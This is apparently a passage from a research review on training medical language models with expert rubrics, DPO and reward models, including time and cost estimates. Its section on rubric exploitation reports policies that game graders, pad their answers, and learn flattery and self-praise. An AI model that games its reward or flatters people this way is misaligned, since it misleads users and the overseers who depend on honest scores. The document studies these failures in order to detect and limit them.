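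GPT-4.1 grades the responses. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, OpenAI compared the model's verdicts with physicians' and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709, which is the average of the F1 scores for criteria that a response meets and criteria that it doesn't. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as between physicians. The grader is therefore about as reliable as another physician, though physicians would still dispute many of its verdicts.

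Experts can save more time by revising a draft. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan with the help of eight physicians. GPT-5.5 proposed changes to 1,030 translated criteria. Specialists accepted 80.7% of its proposals and rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Two other physicians then approved 93.6% without changes. Reviewers may have approved some criteria because plausible drafts are easy to accept, a risk that Hisada and colleagues acknowledge.

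The rubrics had to be adapted for Japan because they contain assumptions about where the patient lives, such as which emergency number to call. When the criteria were changed, the grader reversed 17.7% of its verdicts on them, compared with 7.3% when it graded the same responses again without the changes. Even with criteria written for Japan, two physicians agreed on only 75.6% of verdicts.

### Training on rubrics

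Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Grader's rating after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

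AI models wrote rubrics as useful as the physicians' when they had a good answer to work from. An expert might therefore need to supply only one good answer to each prompt. However, GPT-4o mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test responses, so a policy that learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would also score well on the test.

To save expert time, Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft a rubric for each of their 7,034 questions, and physicians then revised the drafts. Training on the unrevised drafts raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 40.6% to 46.9%, and training on the revised rubrics raised it to 51.0%. The revisions added less on the hardest questions, where the score rose from 5.2% to 21.2% with the drafts and to 22.9% with the revised rubrics. On a separate test of safety and ethics, the model trained on the drafts scored 85.3%, higher than the 81.7% with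 the revised rubrics.

The researchers and physicians then condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles. GPT-5.1 used these principles to write rubrics for 16,872 more questions. With these questions added, the policy scored 52.9% on HealthBench and 27.2% on its hardest part.

The 111 physicians spent a total of 632 hours on the project, or 5.4 minutes per question. In that time, three physicians judged the responses, one suggested revisions and another checked them. That leaves about a minute for each physician, which may be too little time to find subtle errors and could help explain why the revisions sometimes added little.

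In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer judgements. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, then trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search engine would find documents containing the answer.

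The model learned little from a reward based only on whether the answer appeared near the top of the search results. It wrote eight versions of each query, and their rewards differed in only 6.5% of cases, so training usually had no better version to reinforce. A more detailed score for the search results made the rewards differ in 41.4% of cases, but the trained model's queries and the original question still performed equally well, finding an answer in the top three documents about 71.9% of the time. Adding the experts' criteria to the reward raised the trained model's rate to 74.0%.

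This is a modest gain, but it took only about 100 graded examples. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that relying on so few experts is risky, because if those experts have a blind spot, the grader applies it to every output.

### How policies exploit rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with rubrics and checked the grader's verdicts against three stronger models. When GPT-4o mini was the grader, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the policy's newly earned credit at the start of medical training and 65% by the end. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

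The policy trained with GPT-4o mini as the grader also peaked on HealthBench and then lost a quarter of its gain. This is a reason to be cautious about Gunjal and colleagues' results, which relied on the same grader.

One common mistake was to give credit for meeting only part of a criterion. If a criterion requires a response to recommend rest and say when to call a doctor, a careless grader may accept a response that only recommends rest. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) checked the rubrics in HealthBench Professional with a model, which flagged 29.6% of the criteria for combining several requirements. Splitting these criteria would make each requirement easier to check.

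A better grader doesn't help when the rubric leaves something out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

This probably happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something. Listing every way an answer could be wrong is much harder than listing facts it should mention. AI models wrote these rubrics, so physicians might write better ones, although 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench also rewards inclusion. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery and self-praise among the other tricks that policies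 learn.

Longer rubrics are only a partial solution. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that extra criteria helped separate good responses from bad ones at first, but the benefit then levelled off. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), more detailed rubrics led AI judges to mark more medical answers as incomplete, but did not make the judges better at identifying the incomplete ones. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, the judges scored the complete one higher only 49% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

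Experts therefore still need to judge some finished responses without a rubric. For example, in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning matched the treatment decisions in patients' records better on average than models trained by imitation or DPO. But when two specialists reviewed 100 cases, they chose the imitation-trained model's plan as the best 51.2% of the time, the reinforcement-trained model's 26.2% and the original doctor's 22.6%. The specialists often disagreed, so this is weak evidence about which model was better, but the automatic scores did not capture something that mattered to them.

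### Waiting for verdicts

Training with 1,000 updates takes about a week if the policy has to wait ten minutes for a verdict before each update, and 2.7 years if it has to wait a day. Paying the judges more doesn't shorten the delay when it comes from a laboratory test or a patient's recovery.

Collecting verdicts in large batches reduces the number of waits, which helps when verdicts are plentiful but slow. Small batches are better when verdicts are scarce but fast. Asghari and colleagues used 200,000 simulated verdicts, which arrived instantly. If each batch had taken a day, the experiment would have taken 3,125 days, or 8.6 years, with batches of 64, but only eight days with batches of 25,600. Their most efficient method used about a tenth as many verdicts, but would still have needed about 310 waits, or ten months.

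These sums assume that there are enough people to judge a whole batch at once. When experts are scarce, a short delay can become a long one. If 20 specialists share 512 outputs and spend ten minutes on each, a batch takes them 4.3 hours, and a thousand batches would take each of them more than two years of full-time work.

Developers can also keep training while they wait. If a verdict takes a day and the policy updates every ten minutes, the policy is 144 updates ahead when the verdict arrives. With direct human reward, the developer can correct for this by multiplying the update by

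current policy's probability of the output / its probability when the policy wrote it

This ratio becomes unstable for long outputs. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the whole output is 145 times more likely, and one old verdict could dominate the update. Developers therefore often calculate a ratio for each token and limit its effect. In Bansal and colleagues' version, a token in a good output has no further effect once it is 28% more likely than before, and a token in a bad output has no further effect once it is 20% less likely. This keeps training stable but makes the correction inexact.

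A reward model avoids most of the waiting, because the policy can train on its predictions while people judge new outputs. Their judgements improve the reward model as they come in. DPO can use old comparisons without waiting, although those comparisons may contain little information about the policy's current faults.

### Judging long agent tasks

If an agent works for five hours and a person then spends an hour reviewing the work, the judgement arrives six hours after the task began. A thousand updates in sequence, each based on a new judgement, would take 250 days. The reviewer may also miss mistakes, because they have to follow hundreds of actions as well as assess the result.

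Even a correct verdict may teach the agent little. If the agent takes 200 steps and makes its only serious mistake at step 40, a single bad score for the whole task also discourages the 199 sensible steps, and training needs many other tasks to show which step was at fault. Judging the work in stages gives earlier and more specific verdicts, but it could reward plans that look sensible at an early stage and later fail.

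A reward model could shorten the wait for feedback by learning to predict a task's final result from its early stages. It would first need enough finished tasks to learn from, and its predictions could be wrong when the agent starts to work in a new way.

### Correcting a fault within days

Suppose a new model starts giving dangerous advice about one medicine. If the fault is serious, the developer should first block the topic or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Neither step requires training.

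A small set of comparisons and DPO may then be the quickest way to repair the model. Five people who each judge one pair a minute can produce 500 comparisons in 100 minutes. In Savage and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 steps of DPO took between 50 and 160 minutes on a single processor. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters could therefore have a first attempt at a repair the same day. Training through a reward model would probably take longer, because the developer would have to update the reward model and generate and score new responses. However, Savage and colleagues weren't repairing a fault and didn't time training through a reward model. If the right answer is simple and fixed, training the model to imitate it could be faster still.

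A quick repair can cause new problems. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, DPO on pairs of similar refusals made a model refuse fewer unsafe requests. The developer should choose pairs of responses that clearly differ, and test the repaired model on ordinary prompts as well as the faulty ones. The developer should also add the new comparisons to the reward model's training data, or the next round of training might bring the fault back.

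A product with as many users as Cursor could instead learn from their reactions within hours, but it would have to show them more of the faulty outputs.

### Deciding before anyone can look

Some outputs need a decision before a person has time to read them. If a service produces a million responses a day and each takes one minute to check, checking them all would require more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and every user would have to wait. Fixed rules can block particular words or commands, but only a learned judge can assess the meaning of a new response in a fraction of a second.

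Neither method of training directly on human judgements normally produces such a judge. Training may teach the policy to refuse, but this provides no separate check on its mistakes. DPO's implicit reward can score a response, but the score can be unreliable when the wording is unfamiliar.

The developer has to decide how high a score a response needs to avoid being blocked. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 95% of harmful responses but also blocks 2% of harmless ones. Out of a million responses, it blocks 950 harmful and 19,980 harmless ones, and lets 50 harmful ones through. More than 95% of the blocked responses are harmless. A stricter threshold would catch more of the remaining 50 but block more harmless responses.

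People can still check the judge's decisions afterwards. In this example, only about one in 20,000 accepted responses is harmful, so a random sample would rarely include one. Reviewers would probably find more mistakes by also checking responses that narrowly passed and those that users reported.

### Choosing a route for each constraint

| Constraint | Suitable route | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
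| A few hundred or a few thousand expert verdicts | DPO after imitation, or a reward model with careful checks | DPO improved most results on small medical datasets; Shi and colleagues found reward models more accurate with scarce comparisons | DPO is the simpler first choice, but nobody has shown that it is better for small expert datasets |
| Only a few experts | Any route, with raters who hold different views | Physicians often disagree, and the lenience of individuals explains little of this | A single rater's opinions may shape the policy unnoticed |
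| Little expert time | Rubrics with a strong grader | Rubric training raised medical scores, but policies also exploited graders and gaps in the rubrics | Experts should reserve some time for judging finished responses without a rubric |
| Verdicts that take hours or days | A reward model, or DPO on large batches | Simulated experiments show that both large and small batches can work | The time savings come from arithmetic, not from trials with slow human judges |
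| Long agent tasks | A reward model, with human verdicts on stages and final results | None of the experiments above tests this directly | Verdicts on stages should arrive sooner and show more clearly what went wrong |
| A fault that needs correcting within days | Withdrawal if necessary, then DPO on a small set of comparisons | DPO runs on small models took one to three hours | DPO is probably faster than updating a reward model and training on it |
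| A decision before anyone can look | A learned judge, with human checks afterwards | AI graders can match physicians' agreement with each other, but do badly on some tasks | The speed required rules out a human verdict on each output |
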